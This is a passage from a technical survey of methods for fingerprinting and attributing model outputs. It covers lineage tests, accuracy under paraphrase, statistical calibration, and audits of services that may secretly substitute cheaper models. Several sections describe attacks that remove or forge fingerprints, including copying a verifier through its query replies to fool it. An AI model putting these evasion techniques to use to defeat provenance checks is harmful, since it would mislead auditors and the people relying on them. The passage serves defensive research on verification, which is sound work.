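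The suspect then answers the selected questions with the options in every rotated order, and its score is the share of answers that match the source's. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with Qwen2.5-7B as the source. Each cell gives the number of questions, out of 40, on which the suspect's preferred answer matched the source's.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (related) | Qwen3-1.7B (unrelated) |
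|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 | 21 |
| Selected for the source | 39 | 10 |

Guessing among four options would give about 10 out of 40. The unrelated model comes from the same company and product line, so the test does not treat a shared brand as shared ancestry. A fingerprint based on style could easily group the two models.

On 770 pairs of models drawn from 56 public checkpoints, the AUROC was 0.967, and the test detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false acceptance rate of 1%. On another 1,260 pairs, in which models ran with different prompts and settings, it detected 93.5%. Zhang and colleagues assume that the auditor can read the source model's token probabilities, as its owner can, and that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

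If an owner screens many models, most accusations can still be false, as with LLMmap's warnings about unknown models. If 100 out of 10,000 models descend from the source, the test would flag about 88 of those 100 and about 99 unrelated models. A match is much more likely to be correct when the owner tests a single model they already have good reason to suspect.

Embeddings can also serve as evidence of lineage if the auditor looks at how they change. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the source and the suspect four programming prompts and four misspelled versions of each. They collect ten answers to every prompt, embed them with a general-purpose encoder and average the vectors. Subtracting the average for the original prompt from the average for a misspelled one gives the direction in which the misspelling moved the model's answers. With 16 such directions r_i for each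 model, all scaled to length 1, the score is

τ = (1/16) · Σ_i (r_i^S − r̄^S) · (r_i^T − r̄^T)

where S is the source, T is the suspect and r̄ is a model's average direction. Subtracting the average removes whatever a model does in response to any misspelling, such as asking what the user meant. What remains is its reaction to each particular one, and the score is high if the two models react alike.

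Han and colleagues tested this with 13 source models and 149 suspect models, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. The comparison figures for LLMmap come from earlier work on the same collection.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Related pairs recognised at 1% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetPrint | Changes in general-purpose embeddings | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| LLMmap | Trained vectors of answers to fixed questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
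| LLM DNA | Vectors of answers, with a trained classifier | 0.806 | 29.2% |

SetPrint recognises more related pairs than LLM DNA at a strict threshold, despite its lower AUROC, but it still misses about 60% of them. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's directions so that they no longer belonged to the same misspellings as the source's, the AUROC fell to 0.494, which is about chance, so the score depends on how the two models react to the same misspellings. Stemma's figures are much better, but they come from a different set of models and from questions tailored to each source.

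LLMmap's low score suggests that results on telling models apart may not carry over to detecting shared lineage. LLMmap is trained to treat two versions with common ancestry as different models, whereas a lineage test needs to detect what they share.

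## How well does a match survive editing and forgery?

Ordinary editing weakens a text's fingerprint but seldom erases it, at least when the auditor's reference texts have been edited the same way. Forgery is harder to deal with, because a forger can make a classifier attribute an output to a model that didn't produce it. For images, slight changes to each pixel are sometimes enough.

### Paraphrase, translation and summary

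Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the replies of their five chat models and trained a new ordinary classifier on each kind of rewriting. These classifiers identified the source of 91.4% of the paraphrases, 91.8% of the translations into Chinese and 58.1% of the one-paragraph summaries, compared with 97.1% for the original replies. Paraphrasing therefore roughly tripled the error rate. Paraphrases keep the model's choice of points, examples and order, much of which is lost in a summary.

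Modarres and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase the text, telling it to keep every fact and roughly the original length. It reworded either about a third of the sentences or the whole text. They then combined paraphrasing with the edits described earlier, which strip end words, formatting, punctuation and capital letters. With eight candidate models, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

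| Editing | All features together | Word and character frequencies | General-purpose embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.41% | 80.07% | 66.04% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 77.85% | 74.42% | 63.69% |
| Whole text paraphrased | 71.86% | 68.18% | 57.81% |
| Stripped only | 67.04% | 67.76% | 50.94% |
| Whole text paraphrased, then stripped | 55.87% | 53.94% | 41.90% |

With all features combined, paraphrasing the whole text lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and stripping lowered it by 14.4. Doing both lowered it by 25.5, slightly more than the sum, so the two kinds of editing seem to remove different evidence. The embedding's accuracy started lower and fell by about as much, ending below 50% after both edits.

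Editing also makes related models harder to tell apart. After paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy at distinguishing Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B fell from about 65% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy for Mistral NeMo and its student Minitron 8B was almost perfect before these edits and still 83% after them.

### Training on edited text

These percentages come from narrower tests than an auditor would want. Sun and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of rewriting. Modarres and colleagues recomputed their features for every edited version, and their description implies that they also retrained the classifier each time. They report no test of whether a classifier trained on original texts can identify edited ones.

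Suppose model A opens half of its answers with "Certainly" and model B never does. A classifier that attributes texts with "Certainly" to A and all others to B is right about half of A's texts and all of B's, or 75% overall with equal numbers of texts from each. If a paraphrasing tool changes every "Certainly" to "Of course", the classifier attributes every text to B and its accuracy drops to 50%. A classifier trained on paraphrased texts learns that "Of course" indicates A and gets back to 75%. The text still contains evidence of its source after paraphrasing, but using that evidence requires knowing what the tool does.

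A paraphrasing model may also add its own patterns to the text. If GPT-4o mini has paraphrased every training and test text, those patterns are common to all candidates and the classifier can ignore them. A classifier trained only on original texts might instead treat them as evidence of a GPT model, and both studies included one among the candidates.

La Cava and Tagarelli trained their metric-learning detector on unedited articles, and its F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.871 when the models that wrote the articles rewrote them. This is probably an easy version of the problem, since the same model wrote both drafts.

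*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) compares an incoming text with stored references to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. When only the incoming text was paraphrased, which the paper calls the most realistic case, the score dropped by less than one point on each of three test sets. Paraphrasing the references as well made the drop larger, so treating both sides alike does not always help. The method measures how predictable each successive word is and only has to separate people from machines, so these results don't show how much paraphrasing would weaken a fingerprint made of favourite words.

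An auditor who suspects paraphrasing could run the enrolled texts through several likely paraphrasing tools and store a separate centroid for each tool. This is like compressing reference images before enrolling them, but it is less reliable because there are many more ways to reword a paragraph than to compress an image, and human edits are even harder to reproduce.

### Removal and forgery

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to mislead the auditor. An adversary may attempt removal, which succeeds if the auditor gets any wrong result, or forgery, which succeeds only if the output matches a specific wrong generator that the adversary chose.

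Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, rewrote a summary by GPT to look like Gemini's, and a classifier attributed the result to Grok. The rewrite removed GPT's fingerprint but failed to forge Gemini's.

Forgery damages the value of a match as evidence more than removal does. After a removal, an open-set system may report that no enrolled model fits, and the auditor loses a lead. A closed-set system will name a wrong model, but not one that anybody chose. After a forgery, the auditor has an apparent match to a particular company's model. The possibility of forgery also weakens genuine matches, because any provider can claim that a match to its model was forged.

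How much an adversary can do depends on what they know about the verifier, the system that checks the match. Yao and Juarez attacked several published methods for attributing images, including an ordinary classifier from 2020. They used 12 face-image generators and counted only images that the classifier had attributed correctly before the attack.

| What the attacker knows | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
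| The complete classifier | 100% | 99.28% |
| Only images from each generator | 89.83% | 6.08% |

The classifier was 98.38% accurate on untouched images, but that figure evidently doesn't measure how well it withstands an attack. The attacker in the second row had to train a stand-in classifier and hope that whatever fooled the stand-in would also fool the real one. This was enough for removal but gave the attacker hardly any control over which generator the images were attributed to. If the 89.83% of images that were misattributed had been spread evenly over the 11 wrong generators, about 8% of all images would have been attributed to the chosen one by chance.

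When six closely related checkpoints replaced the 12 generators, the same limited attacker succeeded at forgery 54.39% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that a private classifier makes forgery difficult, particularly when the candidate models are closely related.

### Forged text

Yuan and colleagues measured forgery of text under similarly limited access. A Gemini, a Claude, a Grok and a GPT model each summarized the same news articles, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. Four ordinary classifiers of different designs, trained to identify the source model, averaged 85.9% on unaltered summaries.

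The attacker had other summaries by the same four models but never queried these classifiers or saw their training data. For each summary, the rewriting program received only the text and the names of the true and the desired model. The classifiers attributed 60.8% of the rewritten summaries to the desired model, and 70.2% of the news summaries. The best of six earlier rewriting methods reached 33.1% on average. The new method still did better when Yuan and colleagues accounted for the quality of the rewriting, so its higher rate did not come merely from garbling the content.

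The desired model made a difference, as did the type of document, but the averages are enough to show what forgery does to a match. On untouched summaries, the classifiers named the true model 85.9% of the time. The remaining 14.1% was divided among three wrong models, or 4.7% each. If a classifier names Claude, that answer is

85.9 / 4.7 ≈ 18

times as likely if Claude wrote the summary as if GPT did. But suppose the alternative is that someone rewrote GPT's summary to pass as Claude's. The classifier would then name Claude about 60.8% of the time, and the ratio becomes

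85.9 / 60.8 ≈ 1.4

Even when a match is strong evidence against an honest mix-up, it does almost nothing to rule out forgery. The choice between the two likelihood ratios depends on whether anyone had the motive and means to forge the text, which can't be determined from the text alone.

The classifiers in this experiment were trained only on unedited summaries, as an auditor's classifiers usually would be. Yuan and colleagues did not test an encoder trained by metric learning. They also tested only summaries, where the four models express much the same content and a rewriter can change mainly the wording.

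### A limit on every verifier

Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves a limit on how much a better classifier can help against such attacks when the verifier sees only the image.

Suppose a forger has images from a source s and wants a verifier to accept them as coming from a target t. The verifier gives each image x a score f(x) between 0 and 1 for how readily it accepts x as coming from t. A fixed rule limits the forger's edits, for example by capping how much each colour value can change. Without such a rule the problem is trivial, because the forger could replace the image with another.

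Let P be the distribution of the target's genuine images, and let Q be any distribution that the forger can produce by editing images from the source. The robust gap of the verifier is

gap(f) = (average score under P) − (highest average score under any Q)

A gap of 1 would mean that the verifier fully accepts every genuine image and no forgery. At 0, the best forgeries score as well on average as genuine images, and below 0 they score better. Yao's theorem states that

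largest gap of any verifier = smallest TV(P, Q) over all Q

where TV is the total variation distance defined earlier. In that earlier discussion the two distributions stayed put. Here the forger can move one of them towards the other, and what counts is the distance that remains.

Suppose every image is either grainy or smooth. Model A's images are grainy 80% of the time and model B's 30%. The permitted edits can smooth a grainy image but can't make a smooth one grainy.

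- *Passing B's images off as A's.* The forger would need more grainy images but can only make fewer. The best option is to leave the images alone, so the smallest TV is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A verifier that accepts only grainy images reaches this limit, since it accepts 80% of A's images and at most 30% of the forgeries.
- *Passing A's images off as B's.* The forger smooths five in eight of A's grainy images, which brings their share down from 80% to 30%. The edited images now have exactly B's distribution, so the smallest TV is 0 and no verifier can have a positive gap.

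The same two models are therefore well protected against forgery in one direction and unprotected in the other. A poorly chosen verifier can do worse than the limit. If it accepts only smooth images as B's, it accepts 70% of B's genuine images but 100% of those from a forger who smooths everything, a gap of −0.3.

One half of the proof uses the earlier argument about TV, which showed that the largest possible gap against a single known Q is TV(P, Q). Since the forger can pick the Q closest to P, no verifier can guarantee a gap larger than the smallest TV(P, Q).

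The other half has to show that one verifier can achieve this against every permitted attack, even though its designer must choose it before seeing the attack. Yao relies on a minimax theorem, under which it makes no difference who commits first in certain games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem applies because both sides can blend their options. A forger can choose between two edits at random, a designer can average two scoring rules, and the gap changes in proportion to the blend. The designer therefore loses nothing by going first.

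No encoder can raise this limit or the earlier one on accuracy. Yao states the argument for images, but it also works for text because the proof assumes only a finite set of possible outputs and a fixed rule for edits.

Yao also shows that a broad label is no harder to imitate than its members are on average. If "AI-generated" covers several generators, its limit is at most the average of their limits, weighted by how common each is. By the same reasoning, a claim that an image came from some model in a family may be easier to forge than a claim that it came from one particular member.

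Nobody knows how large the limit is for real generators. Yao checked the theorem on invented distributions with 64 possible outcomes, few enough for a computer to calculate both sides of the equation, and the two sides agreed to within rounding error. Real images have far too many possible values for that calculation. An auditor therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular pair of image generators is safe, and a large limit would only mean that a good verifier is possible.

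### Verifiers that an attacker can imitate

A verifier can also fail long before it reaches this limit, if an attacker can build a good enough copy of it. Yao's second result puts a number on "good enough". Suppose the copy's score never differs from the real one by more than ε on any image the forger could produce. Let W be the highest average score that a forger could get with full knowledge of the verifier, and let α be the average amount by which the forger falls short of the best result on the copy. Forgeries made with the copy then get an average score from the real verifier of at least

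W − 2ε − α

The ε counts twice because the copy may score the best forgery too low by ε, so that the forger passes it over, and may also score the chosen one too high by ε. If W is 0.90, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.01, the forger gets at least 0.85.

Yao tested this on verifiers that combined the general-purpose image encoder CLIP with a small trained classifier. Each caption had a real photo, an image from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and one from its successor, SDXL. The verifier's full scores were public. After 2,048 replies from the verifier, the attacker had a nearly exact copy of it, and attacks based on that copy did about as well as attacks made with full knowledge of the verifier.

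Yao tried four forgeries: passing off real photos as AI images, AI images as real photos, and images from each of two Stable Diffusion models as the other's. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, all four succeeded every time. With a limit of 2 steps, three still succeeded every time and the fourth succeeded 89% of the time. The forgeries also scored higher on average than genuine images of the type they imitated. Real photos altered to pass as AI images averaged 0.74, while actual AI images averaged 0.68.

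This verifier was weak to begin with, as it identified only 51.7% of untouched images correctly among the three sources. But better training did not help much:

| Verifier | Accuracy on untouched images | Success of the least successful forgery, 2 steps | The same, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.7% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Retrained on ordinary images | 86.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Retrained to resist attack | 82.1% | 90.0% | 100% |

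The information the verifier revealed to the attacker mattered more. Yao varied this in a larger test with five sources. The percentages are the shares of forgeries accepted when the attacker could make up to 8 steps of change.

| Reply to each query | Simple classifier on CLIP | Small neural network on CLIP | Ready-made CLIP detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all sources | 100% | 100% | 100% |
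| One score | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Name of the best match | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes or no | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Yes, no or "undecided" | 0% | 0% | 9% |

When the verifier hid its scores and answered only yes or no, it still accepted every forgery. Allowing it to decline borderline cases stopped nearly all the forgeries. Yao warns that this does not prove the verifier is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. For the two classifiers in the middle columns, genuine images scored only about 0.01 higher on average than the forgeries, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

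The attacks worked only partly against a verifier that did not use CLIP. An attacker whose own copy of the verifier still used CLIP got 45 of 117 AI images accepted as real photos, but none of 122 real photos as AI images. Yao did not test live commercial services or edits that change what a picture shows.

None of these experiments attacked an encoder trained by metric learning. But if the encoder is public, a verifier that measures distance to a centroid looks just as easy to copy, because anyone who can collect outputs from the target can compute nearly the same centroid without querying the verifier.

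### Keeping the task secret

Yao and Juarez designed SPRINT to deny the attacker such a copy. As noted earlier, it reconstructs hidden pixels instead of using an embedding. For each generator, the verifier uses a secret key to select 32 of the 196,608 colour values in an image of 256 × 256 pixels. It then trains a network on that generator's images to predict those 32 values from the whole image. The score is the mean squared error,

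e(x) = (1/32) · Σ_i (predicted value i − actual value i)²

and it tends to be lowest for images from the generator that the network trained on, because the network has learned how that generator's pixels depend on one another. For identification, SPRINT names the generator whose network has the lowest error. For verification, it accepts a claim if the error of the claimed generator's network is below a threshold.

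An attacker who knows all of this may still not know which 32 values matter. A copy built with a guessed key learns to predict other values, so there is no particular reason to expect an image that fools the copy to fool the original.

SPRINT identified the right generator for 99.17% of images from the 12 face generators, and for 98.83% from six StyleGAN2 checkpoints that differed only in their training data and how it was varied. Attackers who knew the method but not the key succeeded at removal in at most 0.83% of cases and at forgery in at most 0.22%. For attackers who trained a separate classifier on the images, the rates were at most 1.02% and 0.19%. Ordinary processing could do more harm than these attacks, as shrinking images by a tenth changed the answer for 2.35% of those from the six checkpoints.

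Hiding part of an existing fingerprint does not work nearly as well. Yao and Juarez took a public method based on 63 frequency measurements and hid 31 of them from the attacker. The success rate of forgery fell from 99.83% to 14.89%, but removal still succeeded 76.05% of the time, and accuracy on untouched images dropped from 93.57% to 77.09%.

The protection depends on the key. Yao and Juarez measured what happens on the 12 generators when the attacker learns some of the secret positions:

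| Secret positions known | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.42% | 3.18% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.62% | 5.50% |
| 32 of 32 | 68.90% | 36.88% |

A small leak does little harm, but a leak of half the positions raises the success of both attacks about thirtyfold. Yao and Juarez otherwise exclude stolen keys from their threat model, and they also exclude attackers who repeatedly submit altered images to the verifier and learn from its replies. Yao's attacks on the CLIP verifiers relied on such replies, so SPRINT's figures of about 1% don't show how well it would withstand attacks as a service that anyone can query.

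Yao gives a bound for a simplified version of that situation. Suppose any one forgery would work for at most a share ρ of the possible keys, and each query gets one of M possible replies. After q queries, the chance of success is at most

M^q · ρ

With yes-or-no replies and ρ equal to one in a million, the bound after 10 queries is 2¹⁰ / 1,000,000, or about 0.1%. After 20 queries it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A real attacker may need many more queries, but a verifier that relies on the bound must strictly limit how many it answers. Secrecy also doesn't change the minimax limit. If the permitted edits can turn the source's images into a faithful imitation of the target's, the verifier can't tell them apart even with a secret key.

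Yao and Juarez ran their attacks only on closed-set identification. In their verification tests, the adversary was a provider who served a different checkpoint without altering its images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine images, SPRINT wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the substitutes on average, with the errors concentrated in a few pairs of very similar checkpoints. Both kinds of test used only images of faces, in which the eyes, mouth and background are always in roughly the same places. The colour at a fixed position may be much harder to predict in images from a generator that draws whatever its users ask for.

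## What would let someone else verify the result?

Suppose an auditor reports that a disputed text has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with model A's centroid. To judge how strongly that score supports the claim that A wrote the text, anyone else needs to know how often A's own texts score that high and how often other texts do.

### From a score to a probability

To set a threshold, the auditor collects outputs from other generators, leaving out any used to train the encoder, and scores them against A's centroid. With 10,000 such outputs, placing the threshold just below the 100th highest score gives a false acceptance rate of 1%. The auditor then measures the rate again on a second batch, because a threshold fits the outputs used to set it better than it fits new ones.

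Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that false-match rates can change on new data. They tested content fingerprints, which recognise copies of an item, and set each threshold so that 1% of queries would produce a false match. On new images the rate was between 0.2% and 1.3%, depending on the method. On new video it was between 3.2% and 6.8%, because the 500 queries used to set those thresholds came from only 20 clips.

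The *likelihood ratio* expresses how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result if A wrote the text) / P(result if another source wrote it)

If the system accepts 95% of A's texts and 1% of others, an acceptance has a ratio of 95. Bayes' rule combines this with the odds before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose that A is one of 50 equally likely generators. Of 10,000 texts, A wrote 200, and the system accepts 190 of them as A's. It also accepts 98 of the other 9,800, so the probability that A wrote an accepted text is about 66%. If the false acceptance rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, that probability would rise to about 99.5%.

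| Probability before the test | False acceptance 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 50 | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |

The starting probability depends on facts outside the text, such as who had access to which model. An auditor can therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting probability to whoever decides the case.

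Reporting only "accepted" leaves out how strong the evidence is, which can vary widely among accepted texts. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and 10% of model A's texts but only 0.7% of others score between 0.90 and 0.95. A score of 0.93 then has a likelihood ratio of about 14, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 50 that A wrote the text to only 23%. If 60% of A's texts and 0.1% of others score above 0.98, a score in that range has a ratio of 600 and raises the same prior to 92%.

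### How many tests a low error rate needs

An auditor who claims a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 has to show it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent tests is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. Zero errors in N tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs from other generators without a single false acceptance. (Kazempourradi and colleagues ask for 3,688 error-free tests to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, where the rule of three asks for 3,000, because they use a stricter two-sided interval.)

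The tests also have to be independent. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran watermark decoders on four versions each of 85 unmarked images, and most decoders produced no false match in 340 attempts. Counting every attempt separately would put the upper limit on their false-match rate near 1.1%. Because versions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, the researchers counted each image once and reported an upper limit of 4.2%. By the same reasoning, 30,000 texts answering 30 prompts provide far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

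The choice of models that generate the test outputs matters as much as the number of outputs. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 texts from unrelated models but 40% of texts from a student of model A. If that student wrote just 2% of the texts that A did not write, the overall false acceptance rate is about 0.8%, and the 99.5% probability in the example above drops to 71%. An auditor should therefore draw many of the test outputs from the models most easily confused with A, and report a separate rate for each. The Copyleaks system had an average rate of 0.04% on known families but a rate of 74.2% on DeepSeek-R1.

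### Adding up evidence from many outputs

Many weak results can add up to strong evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply. Suppose a test accepts 60% of A's texts and 20% of others. Each acceptance has a ratio of 3, and each rejection has a ratio of 0.5 (40% against 80%). If one model wrote all 20 texts on an account and the test accepts 12 of them, the combined ratio is

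3¹² × 0.5⁸ ≈ 2,080

Starting from 1 in 50, the probability that A wrote them is about 98%.

This calculation goes wrong if the results depend on each other for reasons other than the model. Answers to the same prompt, or texts that went through the same editor, may all score high or low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their average over n texts is

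σ · √[ (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n ]

With r = 0.1, averaging 100 texts reduces the deviation to 0.33σ, about as much as averaging nine independent texts would. Averaging 100 independent texts would reduce it to 0.1σ. Adding more texts with the same correlation would hardly lower the deviation below 0.33σ.

Texts from one conversation carry a further risk, because a model that continues another model's conversation may take on that model's identity. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a reseller could hide a substitution by switching models late in a conversation and leaving the claimed model's text in the history.

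The outputs may also come from more than one model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, services that pass customers' requests on to a model. It distinguishes full substitution, where another model answers every request, from mixed routing, where another model answers only some. An average over the answers can hide mixed routing because most answers still come from the claimed model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) first runs a small pilot to predict how many requests an audit will need. It then reuses the answers to estimate the share of requests that went to another model.

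In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, where its wrong answers are repeatable. They set the cut-off from the reference model's own variation. In a test on 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the endpoints when compared with itself. In simulations of mixed routing, it detected 95% of cases in which another model answered only 15% of requests. Finding no false alarms in 16 self-comparisons is limited evidence, since a true false-alarm rate as high as 17% could still produce that result.

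### Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison of many outputs into a formal test. The auditor sends the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model it claims to run, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = mean k(X, X′) + mean k(Y, Y′) − 2 · mean k(X, Y)

X and X′ are answers from the trusted copy, Y and Y′ are answers from the service, and k is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. The MMD is zero if both sources run the same model. It works like the energy distance that Leshin and colleagues used to monitor endpoints, but it uses similarities instead of distances.

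The two models that answered "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrate the MMD calculation. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the same model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and an answer from model A matches one from model B with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.02.

With a limited number of answers, the estimate will differ from zero even for an honest service. The auditor therefore repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources, as Leshin and colleagues do, and recomputes the estimate each time. The service fails if fewer than 5% of these shuffled estimates are as large as the original. A service that runs the model exactly as the trusted copy does will fail at most about 5% of the time.

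Gao and colleagues compare two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character, so their test uses no embedding. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with compressed weights or added watermarks. It detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. They tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed the test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

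A failed test does not show that the provider swapped the model, because compression or a faulty setting can also change the answers. The size of the change does not identify the cause either, since Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A learned embedding could supply k, for instance as the cosine between two answers' vectors. A poor encoder would make the test miss more substitutions, but the limit on false alarms would still hold if the auditor fixed the encoder beforehand, because the shuffling calibrates the test for that encoder. This use of embeddings has a stronger statistical justification than a threshold on distance to a centroid, but it requires many outputs and a trusted copy of the model.

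The 5% limit protects honest providers from false accusations but doesn't show how many dishonest ones pass. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on six endpoints they set up themselves, three honest and three secretly running another model. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Test | Honest endpoints that pass | Substitutes that pass | Ratio of a pass, in favour of honesty | Ratio of a failure, in favour of substitution |
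|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 97.0% | 5.0% | 19 | 32 |
| Model Equality Testing | 95.3% | 18.7% | 5 | 17 |

Zhang and colleagues also audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed the LLMmap check. If one in ten such endpoints were a substitute, a failed check would raise the probability of substitution to 78%. But the testbed covered only three kinds of substitution, and the ratios may differ for others. They say that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model but does not prove it.

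Honest providers also change their system prompts and settings. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a test against a single reference configuration can wrongly flag such a change as a substitution. *One Token Is Enough* instead sets its cut-offs by comparing many models, so it can test whether a service is closer to its claimed model than other models are.

### Returning a set of candidates

When several related models fit almost equally well, naming one of them overstates the evidence. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set instead. Their method looks for the models from which a target model descends, for example through fine-tuning:

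1. The auditor gives the target and all the candidates the same prompts, and measures how far each candidate's answer is from the target's.
2. A test checks whether the candidates are all equally far from the target on average. It shuffles each prompt's distances among the candidates many times to see how close the closest one would come by chance.
3. If the closest candidate is closer than chance explains, it joins the set, and the test runs again on the rest. Otherwise the procedure stops.

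Suppose the average distances are 0.30, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.61. The procedure adds the first candidate to the set, then the second. If the test does not distinguish between the last two, the procedure stops and returns the first two.

The guarantee is that

P(the set contains every true ancestor) ≥ 1 − α

where α is an error rate that the auditor chooses, such as 5%. It holds only in the limit of many prompts. The prompts must also be independent, the distances must not vary too wildly, and no two candidates may give identical outputs throughout.

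The team tested models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates and α at 5%, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. With too few prompts, coverage fell below the guaranteed level, since a weak test may stop before it has found every ancestor.

The guarantee limits how often the set omits a true ancestor, but not how often it includes models that are not ancestors. A set of all 50 candidates would satisfy it. A second theorem addresses false inclusions, but it assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the target than every other candidate by some gap δ. The number of prompts needed grows as 1/δ², so halving the gap quadruples that number. Two students of one teacher can violate this assumption, because they may be closer to each other than to the teacher. A model's inclusion in the set is therefore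 a reason to investigate it further, and Qiu and colleagues present the method as a first screening step.

The method needs a model that the auditor can query. An auditor who has only a single found text can adapt it by setting each enrolled generator's threshold to accept 95% of that generator's own outputs, then listing every generator whose threshold the text meets. If the true generator is enrolled and the text is typical of its reference outputs, the list will include it about 95% of the time. A long list means the text does little to narrow the choice.

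### What a second party needs to repeat the test

Even a well-measured error rate applies only to the exact procedure used to measure it. A second party who changes any part of that procedure may get a different result, so the auditor needs to fix and disclose the following.

| Part of the procedure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Its weights, the software that runs it and the version of each |
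| Reference data | The outputs themselves, with each generator's exact version, prompts, settings and dates |
| Preprocessing | Every step applied before encoding, such as removing formatting or resizing images, in order |
| Decision rule | The threshold, the outputs used to set it, and proof that it predates the disputed output |
| Error rates | The result for each rival generator and the number of independent tests behind it |

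Small technical differences between machines can change a file's fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues computed fingerprints of the same 200 image files on a server and on a laptop. One older method gave different codes for 89% of the files, and for 23 files the two codes were too far apart to count as a match. General-purpose embeddings such as DINOv2 differed only by rounding, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. In a separate video test, the two machines converted colours slightly differently, which changed up to 2 of the 256 bits in a watermark.

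The team had recorded a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, for every file in its collection. Its audio results still came out differently the second time because the program had drawn background music from files outside that collection. A full rerun by someone else is the surest way to find such gaps.

### Secrecy and a trusted third party

What lets a second party repeat the test also helps a forger. Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked SSCD, an encoder trained with a contrastive loss to recognise copies of an image rather than to group images by generator. They made 60% of unrelated images match a chosen target by changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, and 97% by allowing up to 8 steps. Despite the different training goal, this is better evidence of how a public metric-learning encoder would fare than Yao's attack on CLIP verifiers.

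A secret key, as in SPRINT, makes such attacks much harder but prevents an opposing expert from checking the result. Yao and Juarez note that a leaked secret compromises verification for one generator if each has its own secret, and for the whole system if all generators share the same one.

A trusted third party offers a compromise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, describe an auditor who enrols the models before a service launches, keeps the key, and later needs only the text that the service releases. In their system, SUMMARK, the auditor uses the key to choose a secret list of tokens for each model. The provider runs a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show beside an answer. To check a summary, the auditor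 counts the listed tokens and computes

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and spread that the auditor expects for a summary of that length from the claimed model. The auditor compares Z with a threshold set in advance for that model.

SUMMARK is a watermark, so the provider has to cooperate both at setup and during operation. Passing the check shows only that the summary is consistent with the claimed model. If a separate system writes the answers, the provider could still use a cheaper model for those answers.

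A third-party auditor could hold the key to a passive fingerprint in the same way, and the provider would not have to change its service. Everyone would still have to trust the auditor to be competent and honest. The parties could test the auditor's competence by submitting outputs whose source only they know and counting the errors. They should agree on a limit to the number of these submissions, since every reply reveals something about the secret test. The auditor could also publish a hash of the key and threshold before any dispute, so that a court-appointed expert could later confirm that neither had changed.

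### Other ways to establish where an output came from

A passive fingerprint lets an auditor infer an output's source after the output has been generated. Most alternatives require someone to prepare evidence beforehand, which Liu and colleagues call provenance binding.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Who must cooperate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
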